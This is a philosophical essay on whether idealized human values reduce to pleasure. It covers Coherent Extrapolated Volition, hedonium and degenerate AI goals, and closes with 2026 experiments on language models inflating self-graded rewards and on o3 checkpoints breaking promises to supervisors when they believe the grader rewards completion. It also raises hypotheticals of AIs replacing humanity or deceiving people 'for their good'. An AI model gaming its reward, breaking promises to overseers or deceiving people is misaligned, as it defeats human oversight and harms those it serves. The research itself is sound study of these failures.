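The hedonist might instead exempt only desires for one's own experiences. Crisp suggested a similar restriction in 2003, that things are good for a person because they are both experiences and liked. The woman could then keep her desire for warmth but not her concern for her friend. But if she hated coffee at sixteen and later learned to like it, she could also keep her desire for its taste, which is as much an acquired desire as her love of money. The hedonist would now be sorting desires by what they are for rather than by their origin. Crisp's reason for the restriction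 was the intuition that only conscious experience matters to how well a person's life goes. Anyone who already accepts this has little need for an argument about acquired desires.

Feldman's theory avoids this problem because he does not think being pleased consists in wanting something. A hedonist who wants pleasure to be the only thing left should therefore adopt either his theory or a felt-quality theory.

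### Why pleasure should be exempt

Even if pleasure is a single felt quality, the hedonist still has to explain why the woman should give up her love of money but keep her desire for pleasure, which presumably evolved as a means to survival.

The hedonist could answer that a miser has mistaken a means for an end, whereas natural selection has no ends and so cannot make this mistake. This difference between learning and evolution is real, but the answer defends all inborn desires equally, including the rat's hunger for salt and any concern for their children that parents are born with.

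Crisp's 2003 draft contains another answer. He suspects that people value accomplishment partly because hunter-gatherers rewarded it with food and status. He admits pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but thinks its value depends less on other people's opinions. He adds that all human beings have sought pleasure, whereas some cultures have apparently lacked the individualism that the value of accomplishment involves. This may show that culture did not produce the desire for pleasure, but natural selection would have made the desire universal whether or not pleasure was good.

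Sinhababu's appeal to introspection does not depend on the origin of the desire. He argues that people disagree so much about morality that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable, but he makes an exception for introspection. He thinks a person who attends to her own pleasure can tell that it is good, just as she can tell that an experience of yellow is bright. Evolution explains why she sees colours without making her wrong about how they look, so it could explain why she has pleasures without making her wrong about how good they are.

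Others have defended similar views. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, argues that severe pain gives the person feeling it evidence that the pain is bad. Katz (2008), in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, thinks reasons based on pleasure and pain probably have some objective standing even if other parts of human morality rest on illusion.

Sinhababu's argument works best with a felt-quality theory. If Heathwood is right, when the woman attends to her pleasure in the bath, she finds that she wants the warmth. If Bain is right about pain, when she has a toothache, the state of her tooth strikes her as bad, and she needs a further step to conclude that the pain itself is bad.

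The main reply is that knowing how pleasure feels is different from knowing that it is good. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith argues that if goodness is something beyond the natural world, introspection cannot reveal it, because the way an experience feels is part of the natural world. If a hedonist says instead that goodness is a natural property, identical to the feeling of pleasure, being familiar with the feeling still would not show her that the two are the same, just as being familiar with water does not show a child that it is H₂O.

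Sinhababu could insist that goodness is part of how pleasure feels, as brightness is part of how yellow looks. But then people who agree about how a pleasure feels should also agree that it is good, and they often don't. Heathwood discusses the serial killer Ted Bundy, who reportedly took pleasure in his victims' pain. Many people think his pleasure made things worse, but they need not doubt that it felt good to him. Also, Crisp has thought carefully about pleasure and still changed his mind about whether pleasures share any felt quality, so introspection may not be reliable enough to show that such a quality is good.

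Even if Sinhababu is right, his argument does not support removing the woman's concern for her friend. The woman learns what pleasure is like by attending to her own, and her friend's pleasure is presumably much the same. If how pleasure feels gives her a reason to want it for herself, it also gives her a reason to want it for her friend.

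## Whether extrapolated human values would be reduced to pleasure

An AI that acted on everyone's idealized wishes could change everyone's life, while a woman who took the hedonist's advice would change only her own. If idealizing those wishes left only the desire for pleasure, the AI would protect friendship and knowledge only as means to pleasure. The best-known proposal for such an AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wanted to say what goal people should give a superintelligent AI once they knew how to make it pursue a goal reliably.

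### The clauses of CEV

Suppose that one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. Anyone who simply hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. CEV extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds in detail and predict what they would want under certain conditions, which Yudkowsky sets out in eight clauses:

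- "Knew more." Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- "Thought faster." Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, she would see an easier way and prefer it. The clause also covers thinking better.
- "Were more the people we wished we were." Most people would change something about themselves if they could, and the AI takes this into account.
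- "Had grown up farther together." The AI predicts how people would influence one another, and not what each would decide alone in a padded cell.
- The extrapolation converges. Where nobody can predict what humanity will decide, the AI leaves the options open.
- People's wishes cohere. The AI looks for strong agreement, which is more than a majority vote. A clear, strong preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%.
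- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated." Before asking what Fred's volition is, the AI asks whether he wants a given desire to count towards it.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted." The procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what people's idealized wishes favour.

LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on a forum about AI and rationality, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that extrapolated wishes need not be coherent and that the AI should act only on the coherent parts.

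None of the eight clauses removes a desire because of its origin, though one of Yudkowsky's examples comes close. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and its history and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that if he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so it does not count the plan as part of his volition. The desire's history helps the AI understand it, but the AI excludes the desire because of Fred's own wishes and predictable regret.

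CEV is therefore closer to a survival test, such as Brandt's, than to an origin test. But Brandt wanted only facts to change a desire, whereas Yudkowsky wants the AI to include the effects of other people's company and arguments.

Yudkowsky also thinks that explaining a value does not discredit it. Whatever a person says she cares about, there is a physical explanation of why her brain led her to say so. He is discussing physical causes in general, not learning through pleasure, but a defender of the origin test still has to explain why learning through pleasure discredits a value when other physical causes do not.

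### How people could still lose their acquired desires

Knowing more might be enough to remove acquired desires. Suppose the AI predicts that the woman would stop caring about her friend if she learned that the friendship began with the friend's jokes. Her volition would then no longer include that concern, even though no clause mentions the origins of desires. For her to lose all her acquired desires this way, genetic hedonism would have to be true, because she cannot come to know something false. She would also have to respond to the knowledge by giving those desires up. She might well feel foolish about the money but still care about her friend. Nobody has shown that people generally give up their acquired desires on learning how those desires began.

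If hedonists have a better argument than this, CEV already allows for it. Yudkowsky says that if some chain of moral reasoning would convince anyone who heard it with an open mind, extrapolation would lead to its conclusion. He doubts that such reasoning exists, but a hedonist who is confident of his argument doesn't need to build its conclusion into the AI.

Many people would also gladly lose some of their acquired desires, such as a craving for drink or a need to impress their neighbours, because these desires do harm or seem unworthy. For only the desire for pleasure to remain, they would have to want to lose their curiosity and their love of their friends too. A convinced hedonist might sincerely want this, and the AI would count his wish, but it would be one of billions.

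Yudkowsky originally added rules that would make such a result harder to reach. The AI would need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep it out of one, and it would give less weight to positive instructions from future selves whom people today could not understand. In his example, there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason anyone can now grasp. That might justify protecting the world's cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. A future devoted entirely to pleasure is also very narrow, so the same caution would apply. But in a revision included in the same text, Yudkowsky decided that these rules might make it too hard to correct the designers' mistakes. He no longer thought the starting procedure needed them, so they can't be relied on to prevent a future devoted to pleasure.

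The designers could also bring in hedonism through their theory of what wanting is. An earlier version of the proposal shows how. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Constructing volition*, suggested as a first approximation that a person's volition keeps her values and corrects her beliefs. If *x* is a possible outcome of an action *a*, then:

her decision uses U(*x*) × P(*x* | *a*)

her volition uses U(*x*) × F(*x* | *a*)

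U(*x*) is how much she values the outcome, P is the probability she gives it, and F is how often it really follows from the action. Wei Dai, another member of the mailing list, objected that for any such U and P there are infinitely many other pairs of functions.

Different pairs of beliefs and desires can explain the same choice but give different results once a designer corrects the beliefs. Suppose the woman places a value of 6 on learning a certain truth. One designer concludes that she values the truth itself at 6 and that she is certain of getting it (6 × 1 = 6). A hedonist designer concludes that she values pleasure at 10 and that she thinks the truth has a 0.6 chance of bringing it (10 × 0.6 = 6). In fact the chance is only 0.1. When the designers correct her beliefs, the first still finds that learning the truth is worth 6 to her, but the second finds that it is worth only 1, and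 the AI may then keep the truth from her for her own good.

One way to find out which designer is right is to tell her that the truth probably won't please her. If she believes this and still wants the truth as much as before, the hedonist designer was wrong. The AI in the 2004 proposal might have better evidence, a complete readout of her brain, but it would still need to identify which brain states are desires. If its designer counted only pleasure reactions as real desires, the AI would conclude that she wants only pleasure.

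Yudkowsky opposes tampering of this kind. He argues against biasing the procedure towards compassion and against hatred, because people already judge compassion to be better and the AI should work from their judgment, not the designers' guess. He admits that designers cannot avoid influencing the outcome, because they must choose an initial definition. He jokes that a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves could be called a "volition-extrapolating dynamic".

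Babies are the closest example in Yudkowsky's text to people without acquired desires. He asks what would happen if an AI extrapolated each infant's volition without input from anyone else. A six-month-old may not want to become an adult, so the AI might turn it into a kind of super-infant instead. Yudkowsky calls this following philosophy off a cliff, though he allows that a later civilization might disagree.

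### Volition as lifetime pleasure minus pain

The boldest case for a hedonic result makes pleasure part of the definition of volition. On this view, what a person really wants is whatever course of action would maximize her pleasure minus her pain over her whole life:

W = ∫ [*p*(*t*) − *s*(*t*)] d*t*, from her birth to her expected death

Here *p*(*t*) is her pleasure at time *t* and *s*(*t*) is her pain. No desire has to be removed, because friendship, patience and the love of truth were only strategies for maximizing W all along. This is psychological hedonism applied to what people would want if they reasoned perfectly.

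The formula easily accounts for people who suffer now to be happier later. A visit to the dentist lowers W for an hour and raises it for months afterwards. Sacrifice is harder to account for. The usual answer is that moral and social feelings can be rewarding enough to outweigh the loss. That may be true of someone who gives up a weekend to help a friend move house. But a soldier who dies for her comrades might otherwise have lived another forty years, or about 1.26 billion seconds. If she has half a second to enjoy her sacrifice, her pleasure must be about 2.5 billion times as intense as the average balance of pleasure over pain in those years to make up for losing them. A hedonist could say that she expects forty years of unbearable guilt if she lives. Some soldiers may, but there is no reason to think they all do.

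A hedonist can explain addiction in two ways. One is that the addict's brain treats the drug as a good investment. The other is that the formula describes what an agent would do ideally, and real behaviour only approximates it because brains have faults. The second answer is more convincing, but it makes the definition very hard to test, because whenever people pursue something other than pleasure, the hedonist can say they are making a mistake rather than following their volition. The same argument could be used to defend the view that people really want only knowledge.

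He also responds to the evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately. Drugs and electrodes may separate them, he says, but natural selection favours brains that keep them together. This is plausible as a general tendency, but two things can occur together without one being the aim of the other. The parents Sober and Wilson describe would usually enjoy looking after their children even if their aim was the children's welfare.

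Even if the formula were right, the AI would not necessarily maximize everyone's pleasure. The woman's W contains only her own pleasure and pain, so she would care about other people's only if it affected hers. Yudkowsky worries about a milder version of this problem, in which 80% of people turn out to be selfish when extrapolated. They might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since no selfish voter would lose by it. He calls this a real possibility under CEV, and it would presumably become much more likely if the AI removed everyone's acquired concern for others.

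### The joy of discovery in a pill

Yudkowsky himself does not think people want only pleasure. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls telling the futurist Greg Stock that he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery. Stock replied that the pill would be far more fun than real science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take it.

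He argues that happiness can be one reason for doing something without being the only reason. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he values being free of pain, but he may also have other reasons for taking it. To reduce all values to happiness, one would have to show that nothing else ever counts in anyone's decisions, not just that happiness counts in most of them or even that it always counts most.

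Yudkowsky agrees with hedonists that experience matters, but not that it is the only thing that matters. He sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures nobody will ever see. For him, a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. Stock's pill supplies the joy without the discovery. A world in which machines made discoveries and nobody cared would be missing that joy.

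One reader objected that Yudkowsky had stopped asking why too soon. The reader argued that if Yudkowsky values real discovery and other people do not, valuing it must make him happy, so happiness is by convention the final reason. But the hedonist also stops asking why at some point, as Hume did when he said nobody can give a reason for hating pain. And if happiness is by definition whatever a person finally aims at, then Stock's pill would not give Yudkowsky happiness, however good it felt.

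The post is good evidence that one thoughtful person now has intrinsic desires for things besides pleasure, but weaker evidence about what he would want after extrapolation. Silverstein would say that Yudkowsky learned to want real discovery because it made him happy, and that we should therefore expect him to refuse the pill. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky points out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he thinks something about any good future is bound to horrify people today. So his dislike of a future full of pills does not prove that he would still reject it if he knew more.

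However, extrapolation has to start from the desires people already have. Yudkowsky says that it must start from a person's current self, and that her volition cannot reach down "like a skyhook" to lift her up. A hedonist who expects Yudkowsky to end up wanting the pill must therefore identify a new fact or argument that would change Yudkowsky's mind. Pointing out that a desire came from pleasure supports the hedonist's prediction only if learning this would weaken the desire.

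### Complex values that are still predictable

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that human values are complex. In 2004 he wrote that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, which he represented as parts of a function, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. A designer who gave an AI ten moral principles would at best capture the first ten parts. The AI would then ignore the rest, which he numbered U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ for illustration, even if people protested loudly. He gave the example of the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty.

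Listing friendship beside pleasure may not be enough to protect friendship, because the designer also has to get the relation between the two right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a model with two attributes, the number of meals prepared and customer satisfaction. The target rises with both, but the best attainable outcome sacrifices all satisfaction to serve more meals. Suppose a kitchen has ten units of effort, each of which produces either one meal or one unit of satisfaction, and the target gives 2 points for a meal and 1 for a unit of satisfaction. Five of each scores 15, while ten meals and no satisfaction scores 20. With different weights, or if each extra meal counted for less than the one before, the best outcome could include both.

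de Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. Nobody needs a special drive concerning scorpions to explain this. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, and a scorpion might sting him. People can predict one another's attitudes to disasters that have never happened in the same way.

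This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would have to learn every human value separately, since hundreds of apparent values may turn out to be means to a much smaller number of basic ones. But there may still be more than one basic value. Suppose the woman has only three intrinsic desires: to be free of pain, to know the truth and for her friend to do well. An AI that knew these and her beliefs could predict thousands of her other wants, but two of the three basic desires would still be for something other than pleasure.

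De Font-Reaulx agrees that prediction would be fairly easy if people valued everything in proportion to how pleasant or painful it was. But people's wants could be predictable even if they did not value things this way. He also warns against inferring that whatever a person chooses is rewarding in itself. If the woman visits her friend in hospital and comes home happy, an AI should not assume that she went in order to feel happy.

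De Font-Reaulx's theory does not settle how far to idealize people's desires. He asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe it will hardly affect their health. Under CEV, the AI would act on what the smoker would want if they knew the facts. An AI could use de Font-Reaulx's method to work out which of the smoker's other wants depend on the same mistake, without knowing where any of their basic desires came from.

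### The origin test applied to the wish for truth

One likely reason the woman would want to correct her desires is that she wants to know the truth, including the truth about herself, and does not want to live by a mistake. But Silverstein thinks she learned to care about truth because it made her happy. If he is right, her wish for truth is an acquired desire, and the origin test removes it along with her love of money.

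Afterwards, she has no intrinsic wish to avoid living by a mistake. She will go on correcting her values only if she expects this to bring more pleasure or less suffering. The origin test would therefore have removed her reason for using it. This is a particular problem for adding the test to CEV, because CEV depends on how people wish the AI to extrapolate them, and Yudkowsky requires the procedure to be consistent under reflection.

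A hedonist can reply that the woman can use the test once and then discard it. Suppose a clerk checks the company's accounts only to impress his manager, and halfway through he stops caring what the manager thinks. The errors he has found are still errors, and he has no reason to put them back. Likewise, if her love of money was a mistake, it is still a mistake after she stops caring about mistakes.

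The hedonist can add that she would still want true beliefs as a means to pleasure. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that success in almost any set of goals requires accuracy, and this applies to pleasure too. Someone who wants only to end her toothache still needs to know which tooth to treat.

The second part of this reply gives the hedonist little help. She would value truth only while it was useful, and in the experience machine a comfortable falsehood might serve her better. She might also want her old desires back, since her friend's good news would no longer please her. If pleasure is all she wants, she has a good reason to start caring about her friend again, and the origin test would then remove that concern a second time. An AI could stop this cycle by giving her the missing pleasure directly, if pleasure is a felt quality. But the result would then be stable because the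 AI could supply the pleasure, not because her concern for her friend had been a mistake.

The comparison with the clerk is the hedonist's best reply, and it shows that the origin test does not contradict itself. But it assumes that there were errors to find. An accountant can explain what is wrong with a sum without mentioning anyone's motives. A defender of the origin test must likewise explain what is wrong with learning to love a friend through pleasure. He cannot appeal to people's wish to be free of error, because the test removes that wish. He could exempt the wish for truth, but then something other than pleasure would remain.

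A survival test does not have this difficulty. If the woman learns how she came to love the truth and still loves it, that desire passes the test, and she keeps her reason for examining her other desires.

### CEV in the debates of 2026

CEV is still a proposal, and people disagree about what kind of proposal it is. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* distinguishes it from a related moral theory, which holds that what is right depends on the result of extrapolating people's present decision-making. On that theory, if extrapolation left only the desire for pleasure, people should want only pleasure. In 2004, however, Yudkowsky said that CEV would have no moral authority, and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions if its results conflicted with them.

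Recent work on what goals to give AI often relies less on a single idealized answer. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing, which they take to include health, meaning, character and close relationships. They warn against treating well-being as one objective to maximize, and they want people and communities to keep deciding what the systems should aim at. Under their approach, the woman could ask for help being a better friend, and an AI could not overrule her because her concern for her friends was learned.

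Kazeev and Phan welcome CEV's move from the preferences people reveal to the ones they would have on reflection, but object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since its only standard is still what people would want. They propose that AI should aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values where those limits allow. They point out that the phrase "if we knew more, thought faster" already presupposes accuracy and competence. It does not presuppose honesty, because idealized people might approve of some kindly deceptions. An AI that followed CEV would then deceive people in ways that Kazeev and Phan's proposal rules out.

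Their limits would not prevent an AI from aiming only at pleasure, which it could do competently, honestly and within the law. But it would have to be open about what it was doing, so it could offer the woman an experience machine but not put her in one and tell her that her friend had recovered.

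## Whether pleasure as the only target would be degenerate or unsafe

Suppose that people who lost their acquired desires would want only pleasure, and that a powerful AI acts on that desire. What the AI should do depends on whose pleasure counts, since each person would want only their own.

### Whose pleasure counts

An AI that served billions of such people would have a separate goal for each of them. It might divide the available resources among them and give each person something like a private experience machine. It would have no reason to create new happy beings, because nobody would want them to exist. Each person would want a larger share than the others and want to stay alive to enjoy it.

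An impartial hedonist, by contrast, counts everyone's pleasure equally. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) quotes Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who call for a world in which every individual has "the highest possible level of well-being". If well-being is pleasure, and the AI adds up everyone's, it has no special reason to keep any particular person. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

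Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources. The woman would get 1 unit of pleasure from each, and a super-beneficiary would get 1,000. Giving everything to the super-beneficiary would produce 100,000 units of pleasure, but the woman would get none of the 100 she could have had. She has no reason to agree to give them up, because she does not want anyone else's pleasure.

A hedonist who recommends the larger total needs the premise that pleasure is equally good whoever feels it. One who recommends filling the universe with new beings also needs the premise that the pleasure they would feel is a reason to create them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's phrase, taken alone, could be read as applying only to individuals who will exist anyway. Sinhababu's appeal to how pleasure feels might support impartiality, but removing people's acquired desires does not. An AI that replaced humanity with happier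 beings would be acting on a theory of what is good, and against the wishes people still had.

### What hedonium would be

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits Shulman with introducing the word in a 2012 essay, along with "dolorium" for the equivalent in pain.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must first express happiness as a function the AI can maximize. Bostrom argues that an AI whose final goal is pleasure might turn matter into efficient computers and use them to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. To get more pleasure from the same hardware, it would leave out whatever pleasure does not require, perhaps including memory, perception and language. It might simulate the minds coarsely, reuse the results of common computations, or have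 many minds share most of their machinery. He thinks everyone now alive would probably die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently.

How much of a mind the AI could leave out depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a felt quality, a mind without memory or perception might still have it. On Heathwood's theory, pleasure requires both a want and a belief, so hedonium would need at least a simple want, such as wanting to be warm, and a permanent belief that it was warm.

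### When a target is degenerate

A target is degenerate if its best outcome is one simple state repeated as often as resources allow. Pleasure seems to be such a target, though this also depends on how value grows with resources.

Suppose the AI has one unit of resources to split between pleasure, *p*, and another good, *x*, such as friendship, so that *p* + *x* = 1. If it maximizes *p*, it spends everything on pleasure and *x* is 0. Now suppose its designers give friendship a little weight:

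0.99*p* + 0.01*x*

Moving resources from pleasure to friendship always costs 99 times what it gains, so the best *x* is still 0, just as the kitchen did best by serving meals and ignoring satisfaction. But suppose the value of friendship grows with its logarithm:

0.99*p* + 0.01 ln *x*

The first bit of friendship is now worth a great deal, and each further bit is worth less. The AI should add friendship until the next bit is worth only as much as the pleasure it displaces. This happens when 0.01/*x* = 0.99, so *x* is about 0.01. Both formulas give pleasure a weight of 0.99, but the AI keeps some friendship only under the second.

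This protection is weaker than it looks. If the AI's resources grow from one unit to a million, the condition 0.01/*x* = 0.99 stays the same, so friendship still gets about 0.01 units and pleasure gets the rest. Friendship would keep a 1% share only if the value of pleasure also grew logarithmically. The formula also makes the complete loss of friendship infinitely bad. If the designers used ln(1 + *x*) instead, the first bit of friendship would be worth only 0.01 per unit, compared with 0.99 for pleasure, and the AI would again spend nothing on friendship.

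The same calculation applies to goods other than pleasure. An AI that maximized the number of friendships would look for the pair of minds that took the fewest resources to run and still counted as friends, then copy that pair as many times as it could.

A pure hedonist target does not always favour the most intense pleasure either. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers what happens if each extra degree of pleasure takes more resources than the last. Suppose running a mind takes 1 unit of resources, and giving it pleasure of intensity *q* takes a further *q*². The pleasure per unit of resources is *q*/(1 + *q*²), which is 0.3 at an intensity of 3 and 0.5 at an intensity of 1. The AI would therefore produce more pleasure by making many mildly pleased minds than by making fewer ecstatic ones. Trammell argues that, for this kind of reason, robots spreading through space would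 produce mediocre experiences on many planets before perfecting any of them, though less so if their time were limited. In the example with *q*, the target is still degenerate, because the AI makes the same mildly pleased mind over and over.

### If only suffering counts

If the target contains only the avoidance of suffering, the best possible score is 0, and an empty world achieves it. A world of perfect bliss also scores 0, but a world of a billion delighted people scores lower if one of them has a toothache. Since an AI with this target could never be certain that a populated world would stay free of suffering, it would have a reason to prefer the empty one. The target is no safer when it covers only one person's suffering. Someone with a toothache who wanted nothing except an end to her suffering would have no reason to prefer a dentist to a painless death.

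The hedonic residue includes the desire for pleasure, so it does not generally make an empty world the best outcome. Suppose suffering counts *k* times as much as pleasure. A world with 100 units of pleasure and 1 of suffering scores 100 − *k*, which is higher than the empty world's score of 0 unless *k* is at least 100.

But Olle Häggström, in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), describes a case in which ordinary hedonism also favours an empty world. An AI discovers that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, so it tries to exterminate them all. Häggström acknowledges that many people, himself included, say they are mostly happy, but he thinks evolution may have deluded them. Even if existing people do suffer more than they enjoy, the AI could try to redesign them. It would prefer an empty world only if no mind it could make would enjoy more than it suffered, which is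 much harder to believe.

### What people would lose

People fear these outcomes because the AI might destroy things they now value, maximize a faulty measure of pleasure without producing any pleasure, or act irreversibly on a mistaken theory. A convinced hedonist may not mind losing things other than pleasure, but he should fear a faulty measure as much as anyone.

People who pursue pleasure and people who pursue other things often want the same improvements today. Health, for example, helps people both enjoy life and get what they want, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes. With more powerful technology, the two goals would diverge, and a life optimized for pleasure might become an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* similarly argues that maximizing pleasure is a good way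 to create happy lives now, but that future technology could produce pleasure without anything like a happy life. Hedonists today mostly support ordinary good causes, but this gives little reassurance about what they would do with such technology.

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) traces part of the problem to scoring an outcome only by how people will feel once they are in it. Someone who is horrified now by the prospect of being permanently drugged would be delighted once it happened. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky also says he cares whether people reach a state through their own efforts. He would object to an outside power arranging their lives even if they never noticed.

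Hedonists can answer that if pleasure is all that matters, hedonium is the best possible use of the universe, and the things people would miss were valuable only for the pleasure they gave. They can add that being simple or repetitive is no objection to hedonium, since it would not be bored. As LessWrong notes, some people welcome this outcome, while others take its undesirability as evidence that happiness is not the only ultimate value. Silverstein could discount that evidence for the same reason he discounts refusals of the experience machine.

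In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce predicts a less drastic future in which people rewrite their own genes, phase out the biology of suffering and enjoy "gradients of lifelong bliss". They would still feel better at some times than at others, but even their worst moods would be pleasant. The woman could still be happier when her friend recovered, and would have a reason to visit her in hospital.

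However, an AI that strictly maximized pleasure would not stop there if the same matter could produce more pleasure as hedonium. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* discusses a hypothetical obligation to send self-copying probes across the galaxies at nearly the speed of light to spread bliss, and remarks that politics is the art of the possible. A hedonist could prefer Pearce's future because other people might accept it. But if he would still prefer it when he could have hedonium, he values something besides the total amount of pleasure.

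### Smiles in place of happiness

The best-known dispute about measuring happiness began with *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted powerful machines to love all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this learned ability into more intelligent machines as their emotions, so that human happiness would reinforce the actions that caused it.

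Hibbard warned against reducing happiness to a single number such as an average. If three people have happiness levels of 9, 9 and 3, the average is 7, and a machine could raise it to 9 by killing the third. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, because a mother values each child and attends to whichever one needs her.

Yudkowsky had a different worry, and asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In an email of June 2006, Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, and that such pictures would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky answered the next day that the machine would not be making a mistake by its own standards. Its learned idea of happiness would be its goal, and it would not submit that goal to its designers for correction. The machine could not make molecular faces while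 it was weak, so nobody would have taught it that they don't count, and by the time it could make them, it would be too late to correct it.

*Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's later essay on the dispute, illustrates this with a story that he says may not be true. The US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it did perfectly on photographs the researchers had held back. It then failed the Pentagon's tests because it had learned to recognize clouds, since the photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days. Similarly, a machine trained only on smiles, frowns, cats and boats could have learned a category that includes molecular faces or one that excludes them, because both fit its training equally well.

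In 2004 Hibbard changed his design so that people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's concept of happiness. *Magical Categories* objects that the machine could then mass-produce things that resembled programmers agreeing. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake. A machine built to make people satisfied with their lives would alter them to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this made the argument about smiley faces moot.

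In a message that Hibbard quoted in a 2003 reply, Yudkowsky said that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy the machine's goal, and so would vast numbers of tiny mannequins. These two mistakes are very different for a hedonist, because the drugged people might feel real pleasure but the mannequins would feel nothing.

An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies recounts examples from Bostrom that differ in the same way. An AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into smiles or, if forbidden to interfere with facial muscles, stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI whose goal is to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. The smiles involve no pleasure, whereas the electrodes might produce a great deal. But wanting and liking can separate, as they did in Heath's patient, so an AI that judged pleasure by how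 eagerly people sought stimulation could fill the universe with wanting and very little liking.

### Models that pursue the measure

Africa and Ting (2026) looked for this kind of failure in language models in their experiments for *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They studied wireheading, in which a system manipulates the measurement of its reward instead of doing its task. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1, and manipulation always earns 1. They prove that manipulation is then better by at least 1 − *r*, however much weight the system gives to future rewards.

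Researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news stories. In one condition, an outside score determined the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answers, but the grades had no effect. In a third, the model's own grade was its reward. When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When an outside score set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20.

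Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not affect it, so some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Models that inflated their grades did not always stop doing the task, and Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right. Training rewarded high self-grades, so the inflation is unsurprising. The experiment shows how a corruptible measure can affect training, but it does not show that a model would seek one out.

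Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested something closer to a motive, namely whether a model does what its developers intend or whatever it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers further trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse.

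Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to break the promise to finish. The researchers used checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
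|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate, so its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, although the increase was small or uncertain on some. In a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that outside researchers had trained to cheat for reward, beliefs about the grader shifted one coding habit by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model.

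These results weaken Hibbard's reply to Yudkowsky. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint wrote that leadership regarded any broken promise as a failure. Although it had correct information about what its developers wanted, it then made a promise and broke it, because it predicted that the grader would reward a finished task. An AI could likewise accurately represent what people mean by happiness and still pursue the measure that its training rewarded.

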